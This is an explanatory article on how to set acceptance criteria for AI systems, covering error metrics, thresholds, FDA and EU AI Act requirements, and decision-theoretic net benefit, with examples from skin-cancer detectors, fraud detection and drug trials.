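# How to decide whether an AI system is good enough for a given use

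## What is an acceptance criterion, and why is one accuracy figure not enough?

AI systems that read medical images, screen card payments, drive cars or draft office documents all make mistakes. Anyone who wants to use one has to decide how many mistakes, and of what kind, are acceptable for the job. An acceptance criterion records that decision as a condition, set before testing, that the system must meet before anyone may use it for a stated purpose.

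Acceptance criteria, which are older than AI, are the conditions a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised body will accept it. NASA's *SWE-034*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering handbook, repeats this standard definition. For much ordinary software, a tester can require every output to match the one right answer. An AI system that is right nine times in ten needs criteria based on its error rates and how certain we can be of them.

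### The parts of a criterion

A usable criterion has five parts: a metric (the quantity to measure), the required level, the population and conditions of the test, the confidence required, and what happens if the system fails.

A small industrial case shows how the metric, level and test population fit together in an acceptance criterion. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from camera images. For each image, an expert worked out a range of acceptable answers by hand. The metric was the share of images on which the system's estimate fell inside that range. The system's stakeholders set the level, or acceptance threshold, at 70%. Stakeholders properly include anyone who uses, pays for, is judged by or may be harmed by a system, though in practice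 the people consulted are usually those paying for it. The test population was 42 real images that experts considered typical of normal operation.

The system got 35 of the 42 images right, or 83%. That is a small sample, and a different 42 images could have given a different figure. The researchers therefore drew a thousand new samples at random from the same results, a technique called bootstrapping, and obtained a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true rate) of 71% to 93%. Even the bottom of that range is above 70%, so the system passed. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing decision-support systems in healthcare, also requires the whole 95% interval to lie on the acceptable side of the threshold for several of its measures.

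The margin was narrow, as one more wrong image would have lowered the bottom of the interval to about 69%. The errors were on difficult images, with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck, so results could be worse on a foggier platform. Albertini and colleagues advised monitoring the system in use.

Under NASA's handbook, a customer can either reject a product that fails or accept it on conditions that both sides agreed beforehand. Agreeing beforehand matters because a developer who picks the required level after seeing the results can always pick one just below them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same principle to updates of AI medical devices. Under its guidance on planned changes, manufacturers write the acceptance criteria for an update into a plan that the agency authorises in advance. Missing the specified performance can count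 as a deviation from the plan, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission.

### A 99.8% accurate program that finds nothing

Accuracy, in the technical sense, is the share of all answers that are right. It is the figure people quote most, but it is close to useless for rare conditions.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 20 have melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. Program A always answers "no melanoma". Program B, an imaginary detector, flags 19 of the 20 people who have melanoma and 30% of those who don't.

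| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged (true positives) | 0 | 19 |
| Melanomas missed (false negatives) | 20 | 1 |
| Others flagged (false positives) | 0 | 2,994 |
| Others left unflagged (true negatives) | 9,980 | 6,986 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 95% |
| Specificity | 100% | 70% |
| Precision | undefined (no flags) | 0.6% |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the program flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Prevalence is the share of real cases among the people on whom the program is used, which here is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Program A's accuracy is 100% minus the prevalence, or 99.8%, the same as any program that flags no one would score.

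Program B's rates are realistic. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the English health service on treatments, covers a skin-lesion analyser called DERM. It cites 95% sensitivity for melanoma, and specificity for skin cancer in general of 70% to 73% at two hospital trusts. But DERM assesses patients whom a family doctor has already referred urgently, and about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to have skin cancer. Among 10,000 such patients, a detector with program B's rates would flag 570 of the 600 with cancer, along with 2,820 people without it. Precision rises from 0.6% to 17% with the same software, because cancer is more common among these patients.

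Medical criteria rely on sensitivity and specificity because these don't change automatically with prevalence, but both still vary with the mix of patients and how people use the tool. In the evidence NICE considered, DERM's specificity ranged from 42% to 73%.

HealthLeaders' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), an Associated Press story, also reports a 99.8% figure, for DERM's accuracy in "ruling out cancer". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim as a warning, since a program that never found melanoma could score about as well across the whole population. The warning is right in general but a little unfair to DERM. According to Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024), the 99.8% is a negative predictive value, meaning that 99.8% of the patients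 the software cleared had no cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. In a group of patients of whom 6% have cancer, clearing everybody would give a value of only 94%, so the figure does reflect some skill. However, it doesn't show how many people without cancer the software flagged.

Accuracy can also mislead outside medicine. Albertini and colleagues also examined a working fraud detector for card payments, tested on about 109 million transactions, of which 9,033 were fraudulent. The detector caught 8,951 of the frauds, missed 82, and wrongly flagged 10,365 legitimate payments, for a total of 10,447 errors. A program that called every payment legitimate would have caught no fraud, yet it would have scored higher on accuracy because it would have made only 9,033 errors.

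The company sensibly ignored accuracy and required the detector to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 99.1%, with an interval of 98.6% to 99.7%, and is now in use. But this requirement is also a single figure, and a program that flagged every payment would pass because it would catch every fraud. Adding a limit on false positives solves this problem only if someone works out how many false alarms the limit allows. Albertini and colleagues give "below 10%" as an example of a limit on the false positive rate. At this company's volume, that would allow nearly 11 million false alarms.

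### Operating threshold and acceptance threshold

Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses the score at which the detector flags a case. That cut-off is the operating threshold, which people often confuse with the acceptance threshold.

Two older melanoma devices show the difference between an operating threshold and an acceptance threshold. Nevisense passes a weak current through a skin lesion and gives a score from 0 to 10, with scores of 3.5 or more counted as positive (FDA, 2022). The 3.5 cutoff is an operating threshold, and lowering it makes the device catch more melanomas but also flag more harmless moles. MelaFind, which works from images taken at several wavelengths of light, had a target in its main trial of at least 95% sensitivity, shown with 95% confidence. This sensitivity target is an acceptance threshold because people use it to judge the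 device, and it doesn't correspond to any setting on the device.

At its cut-off of 3.5, Nevisense caught 96.6% of the melanomas in its main study, with a specificity of 34.4%. Since 265 of the 1,943 lesions were melanomas, its overall accuracy was roughly 43%. Program A would have scored 86% on the same lesions. The FDA still approved Nevisense in 2017, and the low accuracy was not a good reason to refuse. Dermatologists use the device on lesions that already worry them, as one piece of information before deciding on a biopsy, and an unnecessary biopsy does much less harm than a missed melanoma.

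A test result holds only for the cut-off used in the test. Under the FDA's final order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), a manufacturer that changes the cut-off will probably need new clearance, unless the change follows a plan the agency has already cleared. One popular metric, AUROC, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. This makes it useful for comparing models, but a clinic has to run its detector at one cut-off, and a good AUROC does not guarantee good performance at that cut-off.

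### The model and the whole system

The figures so far mostly describe a model, the software that turns an input into a score or a label. A hospital or a bank uses a system, which includes the model and its cut-off, the screen that displays the result, the staff who enter the data and read the result, and the safeguards for when the model is wrong. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all those safeguards in place. A system's context of use is the role it plays in a decision, together with who uses it, where, on whom, and what else they consult.

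Microsoft Research's *AI Models vs. AI Systems* describes a model that predicted with 87% accuracy whether patients in an online therapy programme for depression and anxiety would improve. Research with the coaches who guided those patients found that a single screen listing the predictions for all of a coach's patients could demoralise the coach. The designers therefore put each prediction inside the patient's own file, next to the other clinical information, without changing the model or its accuracy. The example also shows why a criterion has to define "positive". Here a positive was a prediction of improvement, so false positives were the worse error, because a patient who needed extra help might not get it. False negatives are worse in melanoma detection, where a positive is a prediction of cancer.

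Having a health professional review the model's results can catch more cancers, but it reduces the time the software saves. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, adding this review could raise that to about 98%, which means missing 20 cancers per thousand instead of 50. At the two trusts already mentioned, however, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge, and the main reason for buying the software was to save dermatologists' time. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were also unsuitable for DERM, for reasons such as hair covering them or their position on the palms or soles, and a sensitivity figure for the model excludes these lesions.

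The FDA's order deals with the problem by requiring tests of both. The software on its own must show at least 90% sensitivity for the lesions most likely to spread, or the manufacturer must give a clinical justification for a lower figure. Doctors using the device must also characterise lesions more accurately than doctors without it. A device could pass the first test and fail the second if doctors ignored it or trusted it too much.

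### Four choices, each with a value judgement inside

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examine the European Union's legal requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They argue that four choices determine whether a model counts as accurate enough, and that none is purely technical.

The first step is to select metrics, which determine which errors count. Accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless referral, and precision ignores missed cases entirely. A developer can multiply one kind of error by some factor to give it more weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even this assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, and not everyone accepts that.

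Someone then has to balance the metrics by deciding how much of one good thing to give up for another. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12* warns government bodies that a single metric can create false confidence, and tells them to choose several and weigh the harms of false positives against those of false negatives. Combining the metrics into one score can hide this trade-off. A common example is the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is pulled towards the lower of the two. The fraud detector above has an F1 of about 0.63, but so would a detector that missed some 3,300 frauds instead of 82 and raised some 3,300 false alarms instead of 10,365. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank and its customers. Keeping the metrics separate shows this difference, but someone must still set an acceptable level for each.

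The third choice, how to measure, involves a value judgement, even though it looks like the most technical of the four. The test data must resemble the people on whom the system will be used, and someone has to decide which resemblances to require. A developer may match the test set to the population by sex and, separately, by ethnicity, and still include too few black women to notice that the system fails them. In the two DERM studies for which NICE gives figures, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. Newer company data showed no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small, and NICE's committee asked for a health professional to review those patients' cases until there is more evidence.

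The acceptance threshold comes last, and setting it requires an explicit judgement about how much harm is tolerable. The same result can pass or fail depending on that judgement. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports 93.7% sensitivity for melanoma in a study of DERM+, from the company behind DERM. That is above the 90% in the FDA's order but below the 95% that MelaFind's makers had to show. These comparisons do not yet take the confidence interval into account.

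People set such levels in three ways. They can set an absolute target, like the FDA's 90%. They can compare the system with a baseline, which may be a human, current practice or no service at all, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that "as good as a human" could mean as good as the average practitioner or the best one. Or they can measure the benefit of correct flags and the harm of false ones on a common scale, and accept the system if the benefit is larger. These methods can be combined. The FDA's order, for example, pairs a target for the software with a comparison between doctors who have it and doctors who don't.

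## How do the intended use, the users and the surroundings set how strict a criterion should be?

A criterion should be stricter when a wrong answer would do more harm, and when fewer other checks could prevent that harm. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a method for judging both. It is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

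The first three of the method's seven steps produce a risk rating. First, the company writes down the question it wants to answer. Second, it describes the context of use, including whether other evidence will help answer the question. Third, it rates two factors, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be, based on how severe and how likely the harm is. Model risk combines the two factors and rises as either rises. The remaining steps are planning the tests, running them, reporting the results and deciding whether the model is adequate.

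The company has to rate the two factors separately. It rates the consequence of the decision without considering how the AI will be used, so it can't lower that rating just because it trusts its model. The overall risk rating applies to a particular use of the model, so the same model can be high risk in one job and low risk in another.

### Drug A: who can go home after a dose?

The FDA works through two invented examples. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. For a new trial, the company wants an AI model to predict each person's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics recorded at the start. People with a low predicted risk would go home and be monitored as outpatients.

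In this context of use, the model's output alone determines which participants are considered at low enough risk to go without monitoring in hospital, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction somewhere without proper treatment. Together, these make the use high-risk.

The FDA's example ends with that rating and leaves open what the company should measure. Keeping a low-risk person in hospital uses a bed unnecessarily, while sending a high-risk person home could kill them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction. A model that identified 19 of them would have a sensitivity of 95%, but one person would have a life-threatening reaction at home, whereas nobody would under the old rule. A sensible criterion would limit the number of reactions among the people sent home. It would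 also set a minimum number of people who can leave, since a model that kept everyone in hospital would meet the limit without being useful.

### Drug B: are the vials full enough?

Drug B is an injected medicine sold in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from camera images. If a vial holds too little, a nurse may be unable to draw out the labeled amount or may combine several vials to make up one dose. Either could lead to a medication error, so the FDA rates the consequence of a wrong decision as high, as with Drug A.

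The difference is that the manufacturer also has evidence independent of the AI, because it measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing a batch. The FDA rates the model's influence as low for this reason, and the overall risk as medium.

Measuring a sample protects patients better against widespread faults than against scattered ones. Suppose the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a badly adjusted filling machine has underfilled a tenth of the batch, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one underfilled vial. If only ten vials are underfilled, the chance is about 5%. For scattered faults, the AI is practically the only check, so "low influence" seems too generous, and the manufacturer would do well to set a separate, stricter requirement for them. Any backup lowers a model's influence only for the errors that the backup can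 catch.

### From a rating to a criterion

The FDA says that acceptance criteria should be stricter for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, and that companies should describe those criteria in more detail. For some low-risk models, the agency may ask for very little information about the model, its data and its testing, but for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and more.

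But the draft ranks uses by risk and doesn't convert the ratings into numerical criteria, so the company with Drug A still has to choose between, say, 95% and 99.9% sensitivity. The agency strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the test plan with its staff before they run the tests, so that somebody other than the developer has a say in how strict the criterion is.

A company whose model falls short has several options under the draft:

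- add other evidence, so that the decision rests less on the model
- test more rigorously, or add more data for developing the model
- put safeguards in place to reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject the proposed use, or revise it.

Several of these change only how the model is used. With Drug A, a doctor could examine everyone the model marks as low risk before they leave. That would reduce the model's influence, although a wrong decision would still have serious consequences.

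Companies may be tempted to add a nominal reviewer to claim a lower rating. A doctor who has two minutes per patient and sees only the laboratory values the model has already used will rarely have grounds to disagree with its output. The FDA partly guards against this by asking companies to test the human and the AI as a team whenever a person is involved in the decision, which should show whether the doctor adds anything.

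As far as the public record shows, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's web page labelled it "Draft Level 1 Guidance" in March 2026, and Drug Discovery News listed it as pending in July. The guidance was never binding, and companies may use other approaches that satisfy the law. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, reports that the FDA and its European counterpart agreed on ten principles in January 2026. One of them shares the guidance's underlying idea that validation, safeguards and oversight should depend on the context of use and its risk.

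### A tool that replaces a check and a tool that adds one

How well a system must perform can depend on its role, even when the disease, the software and the patients' skin are the same. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner (GP) notices a suspicious lesion. If an AI tool replaced the dermatologists' yearly check, they argue, it would have to perform better than the dermatologists. If it only supplemented the GP's examination, a lower level of performance might be enough.

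In the FDA's terms, the consequence of missing a melanoma is high in both jobs, but the tool's influence differs. The argument is sound, but the meaning of "supplement" depends on what happens when the GP and the tool disagree. The following figures are invented and assume that the GP and the tool make mistakes independently of each other.

| Who gets referred | Melanomas referred | Harmless lesions referred |
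|---|---|---|
| Anyone the GP suspects (no tool) | 60% | 10% |
| Anyone the tool flags (no GP) | 90% | 30% |
| Anyone flagged by either | 96% | 37% |
| Only those flagged by both | 54% | 3% |

If a flag from either the GP or the tool is enough for a referral, the tool can't take away a referral that the GP would have made. Even a mediocre tool then finds some extra melanomas, so the criterion should strictly limit how many harmless lesions it sends to the specialists. If both have to agree, patients are worse off than with the GP alone, even though this tool is quite sensitive, because 54% of melanomas are found instead of 60%. The clinic would save appointments but miss more cancers, so the criterion should be very strict about misses. In practice the GP and the tool will often make mistakes on the same odd-looking lesions, so the gain under the first rule and the loss under the second would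 both be smaller.

A description such as "supports the GP" is therefore too vague to set a criterion. It needs to include the rule for when the GP and the screen disagree, and whether GPs follow that rule. A GP who was ready to refer a patient may well change their mind when the screen classifies the lesion as harmless, and then the clinic is following the "both" rule without having chosen it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a tool that sorts patients by urgency may be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing examination, because it helps specialists to first see the patients most likely to have cancer. They also note that patients may find it harder to contest a decision by an AI system than one by a doctor, which is a reason to demand more of the AI than of the person it replaces. Where the AI does something nobody did before, there is no existing procedure to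 compare it with, so someone has to judge the possible harms directly.

### The people who use it

The best evidence that users matter comes from a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Each participant had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned participants either to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

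When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Much information was lost when people talked to the models. People left out symptoms that mattered, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from its other suggestions. The models' advice also depended on wording. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

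These models would have met a criterion of "names the right condition in 90% of cases" if they were tested on written descriptions, but fallen far short of it if they were tested with people. Simulated patients would not have solved the problem, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated conversations did not predict the failures they saw with real participants. The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A newer model may well ask better questions and close part of the gap between the two results. But a developer can only find out by testing it with people, because the gap doesn't show up when the model is tested alone.

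Professional users can fail too, but they usually know which facts matter and have some chance of noticing a bad answer. Regulators have begun to consider whether to treat professional and lay users differently. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a possible way of rating medical devices that use generative AI, based on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), tools for patients may need tighter controls because people without medical training are less able to recognise errors.

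The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business federation, objects to this in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), arguing that a tool should not count as higher risk just because a patient uses it. A tool that gathers information for the patient's next appointment is much less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today. The Chamber thinks risk depends on how the output leads to treatment, including how urgent the situation is and who reviews the output before it affects treatment.

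The Chamber represents device makers, who would pay for tighter controls, but the distinction is fair and fits the FDA's idea of decision consequence. The Oxford results don't quite support either side. Participants struggled only partly because they failed to spot errors, since they often did badly even with models that had the right answer available. That seems to me a better reason to require developers to test patient tools on patients than to presume that every patient tool is high risk.

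The Chamber's other complaint applies to any rating of this kind, including the one for drugs. It says the two axes do not give manufacturers or reviewers a consistent basis for placing a device, so two companies could rate similar products differently. It asks for worked examples, which would help with this. It also warns of sharp steps between categories, where a small change in a device's description can lead to much stricter requirements and companies design their products around the boundary. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk instead.

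### The surroundings

A system can also meet its criterion at one site and miss it at another. Common causes are differences in image quality, workload and population. The FDA's drug guidance uses the term "data drift" when the data a model receives in use differ from the data its developers had.

When an image is poor, the software can answer anyway, with more mistakes, or refuse to answer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of cancers in readable images but refuses one image in five. If every patient with an unreadable image sees a specialist, the refusals cause no missed cancers, though the specialists get more work. If staff treat "no result" as "nothing found", the detector catches only 76 of every 100 cancers, assuming that cancer is equally common among patients with unreadable images. A criterion should therefore count the refusals and state what happens to those patients. The type of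 camera also matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test can hide medically important failures if its images don't reflect the mix of devices in use.

The number of patients a clinic can see limits how many flags are useful. The detector described earlier, with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, would flag 3,390 of 10,000 urgently referred patients. If those patients arrive over a year and the clinic can see 250 flagged patients a month, 390 will still be waiting at the end of the year, about 66 of them with untreated cancer. A clinic that can see 300 a month would have no such backlog and could reasonably accept the same detector. Heavy workloads also weaken human review, because a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept whatever the model suggests. The model then has more influence in practice than the description of its use indicates.

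A change in population can make an old criterion too lenient even if the model works as well as before. In the Drug A example, 20 of 1,000 participants would have had the reaction, and a sensitivity of 95% meant sending one of them home. If the next trial enrols sicker people and 60 would have the reaction, the same sensitivity means sending three home. To keep the number at one, the company would have to require a sensitivity of at least 98.3%. The model may also be less sensitive in the new trial, because it was trained on data from healthier people. The FDA suggests testing on data from a different trial or health system, which can reveal such a drop before anyone relies on the model.

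### "Appropriate" accuracy in European law

European law also ties the required level of accuracy to the use. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". A system is high risk if its use is on a list of sensitive ones, in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission takes "accuracy" broadly, to mean a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, which is different from the share of answers that are right.

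Article 9 requires providers, the companies that develop systems and put them on the market, to test those systems before sale. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a level expressed as a rate or a probability, such as catching at least 95% of melanomas. Since the provider also writes the description of the intended purpose, it has some control over how strict the threshold needs to be. Article 9 limits that control by making providers consider foreseeable misuse as well, so a company can't ignore use by the public just because its instructions mention only doctors.

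These duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. A melanoma detector would probably fall into the second group.

The details are supposed to come from European technical standards. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but once the EU has formally adopted the standards, a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Two of these standards are still drafts: prEN 18228, on risk management, and prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. In January 2026 the standards bodies still listed prEN 18229-2 as "under drafting". It is meant to cover how to choose, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will specify what level of performance is good enough, because European standards usually avoid such value judgements and experts in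 many fields disagree about acceptable error rates.

Critics can therefore argue that "appropriate" is too vague to be a legal requirement. The EU's own guide to product rules says that requirements should be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. Yet Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, official guideline, benchmark or court ruling that explains what the word means. Providers can be fined up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules, and in most cases they assess their own compliance. Without a clear requirement, a careful company may spend heavily to reach a higher level than it needs to, and a careless one can choose a level it already meets.

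In reply, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that "uniform thresholds cannot work" across so many uses. This is hard to dispute. A requirement of 95% sensitivity would be too lenient for Drug A and unnecessarily strict for a tool that only adds referrals to those a GP already makes. It would have no clear meaning for a system that marks essays.

However, the reply is only an argument against a single number for all uses. Regulators can set numbers for narrow uses, as the FDA did with its 90% target for skin-lesion software, and the reply doesn't rule out a European figure for the same kind of device. The Act's vagueness is reasonable in a law that covers uses as different as exam marking and medical scans, but it becomes a weakness if nobody sets more specific requirements for particular uses.

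Fixing thresholds in advance only partly helps, because a provider can still choose a low one. A provider that sets a threshold of 60%, tests its system and scores 65% has followed the sequence in Article 9. An authority that finds 60% too low would have to argue that it was not appropriate to the intended purpose, without a published figure to cite. The provider's technical file must list its metrics and justify them, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that it also record the reasons for the threshold. The authority could then at least examine what the provider assumed about the harm of a miss, who would check the output, and which patients it had in mind.

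## How are the costs of errors turned into a required level of performance?

Any threshold a company sets, whether 60% or 95%, implies an assumption about how much harm each kind of error does. Using decision theory, the company can instead start from those harms and calculate the performance the system needs. The calculation requires only one value judgement, about how many false alarms the company would accept for each correct flag.

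### When is it worth acting on a suspicion?

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have cancer. If the patient has cancer, the biopsy brings a benefit B, because treatment can start earlier. If not, it does harm H, through pain, worry and the risk of infection. Both are differences from what would happen without a biopsy. If the probability of cancer is q, the expected benefit is q × B and the expected harm is (1 − q) × H. The benefit is larger whenever q is above a threshold p:

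p = H ÷ (H + B)

If finding a cancer does nine times as much good as a needless biopsy does harm, the threshold, p, is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The exchange rate, w, is the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive, or H ÷ B. It also equals p ÷ (1 − p), so a threshold of 10% means an exchange rate of 1/9.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule that a machine learning system should give whichever answer has the lowest expected cost, whether that cost is money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. It can therefore be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate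 one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 payment only if it is above about 40%. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which amounts to a 50% cut-off for both payments.

It is easy to make mistakes when listing the costs. Elkan describes a public set of German loan data whose cost table puts the loss from a bad loan at 5 and the profit lost by refusing a good customer at 1, with no cost for either correct decision. Suppose a bank has one customer of each type: good and granted a loan, good and refused, bad and granted, and bad and refused. It loses 4 overall. With four customers who all repay, it gains 4, a difference of 8. The table gives a difference of 6, because the profit from a good customer is entered as a loss when the bank refuses the loan but not as a gain when the bank grants it. The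 cut-off for refusing a loan is the same either way, a one-in-six chance of default, but the table would mislead anyone who used it to compare results on two different groups of customers. Elkan advises measuring every benefit and harm relative to the position before the decision.

### From one patient to a whole system

To judge a system, we have to add up its correct flags and false alarms over everyone it is used on. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to do this for medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They reasoned that the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs a false positive against a false negative. Their measure is called net benefit:

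net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity × prevalence is the number of true positives per person tested, and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) is the number of false positives per person tested. Multiplying the false positives by w converts them into an equivalent number of true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding seven real cases per 100 people tested, without any false alarms.

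Two options need no system at all. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. Acting on everybody finds every case but also affects every non-case, so its net benefit is prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × w. A system is worth using only if it beats both, and rearranging those two requirements gives a single condition:

(1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity < w × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence < sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

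The middle quantity compares the total harm of acting on all the non-cases with the total benefit of acting on all the cases. If it is above the upper limit, the system's false alarms outweigh the cases it finds, and acting on nobody would be better. If it is below the lower limit, the missed cases outweigh the false alarms avoided, and acting on everybody would be better.

### The same classifier in two settings

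If a disease affects 1% of people, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will find 90 of the 100 real cases among 10,000 people and raise 990 false alarms. In one clinic, a flag leads to a harmless repeat test, and the doctors would act on a 1% chance of disease. In another, it leads to an invasive biopsy, and the doctors would act only on a chance of at least 10%.

| | Repeat test (p = 1%) | Biopsy (p = 10%) |
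|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate w | 1/99 | 1/9 |
| Net benefit of the classifier | +0.008 | −0.002 |
| Net benefit of acting on everybody | 0 | −0.10 |
| Net benefit of acting on nobody | 0 | 0 |
| w × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence (must be between 0.11 and 9) | 1 | 11 |

The classifier is worth using in the first clinic but does more harm than good in the second, although its error rates are the same in both. The second clinic can also use the calculation to set a requirement for the developer. At nine needless biopsies per case found, 90 true positives justify at most 810 false alarms, which is 8.2% of the 9,900 people without the disease. Specificity therefore has to be above 91.8% if sensitivity stays the same. A system at 92% would be barely better than using no system, so the clinic might ask for a net benefit of at least 0.005, which requires a specificity of about 96.4%.

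Where doctors already act on everybody, a system can fail in the opposite way, by missing too many cases. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, imagine 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood. All of them would normally have a biopsy, and 25 have high-grade cancer, the kind that needs treatment. A new marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer, a sensitivity of 88%. At an exchange rate of 1/9, the net benefit per 100 men is 16.7 if everybody has a biopsy and 16.4 if only those with a high marker do. The marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy, but the three cancers it misses outweigh that benefit, so the men would be slightly better off without it.

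Many systems produce a probability for each person, and the clinic should then also use p as the operating threshold. This works only if the probabilities are right. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, by Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, gives the example of a model whose predictions are all divided by ten. The order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer now sees a figure of 4% and declines the biopsy. A change in prevalence causes similar errors. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, provided that the cases and non-cases themselves look the same as before. For example, if a model gives a patient a 10% risk in a clinic where 6% have the disease, the corrected risk in a population where 1% have it is about 1.7%.

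Using the system may itself be a burden. If a prostate model needs an MRI scan, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many scans a doctor would order to find one cancer if the model were perfect. If the answer is 30, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit. An evaluator could treat the time staff spend checking an AI system's output the same way.

### Where do exchange rates come from?

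Sometimes the rate follows from what is known about the treatment. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A better treatment makes a correct flag more valuable, so a system that used to raise too many false alarms may become acceptable when a new drug arrives.

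Existing rules can also supply the exchange rate between errors. NICE's *Suspected cancer*, the guideline on when English GPs should refer patients, generally recommends an urgent referral when a patient's symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. This threshold gives an exchange rate of 3/97, so NICE accepts about 32 needless referrals to find one cancer. Few of its earlier recommendations applied to risks below 5%, which corresponds to 19 needless referrals per cancer found. NICE lowered the threshold to improve diagnosis, after considering the financial and clinical costs of referring more people. For children and young people, it went below 3% but didn't give a figure.

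The 3% threshold is a committee's judgement, which NICE has described as pragmatic and reached by consensus. It was still in use in April 2026, when the committee limited a recommendation about unexplained weight loss to people aged 60 and over, because the evidence showed a risk of at least 3% in that group.

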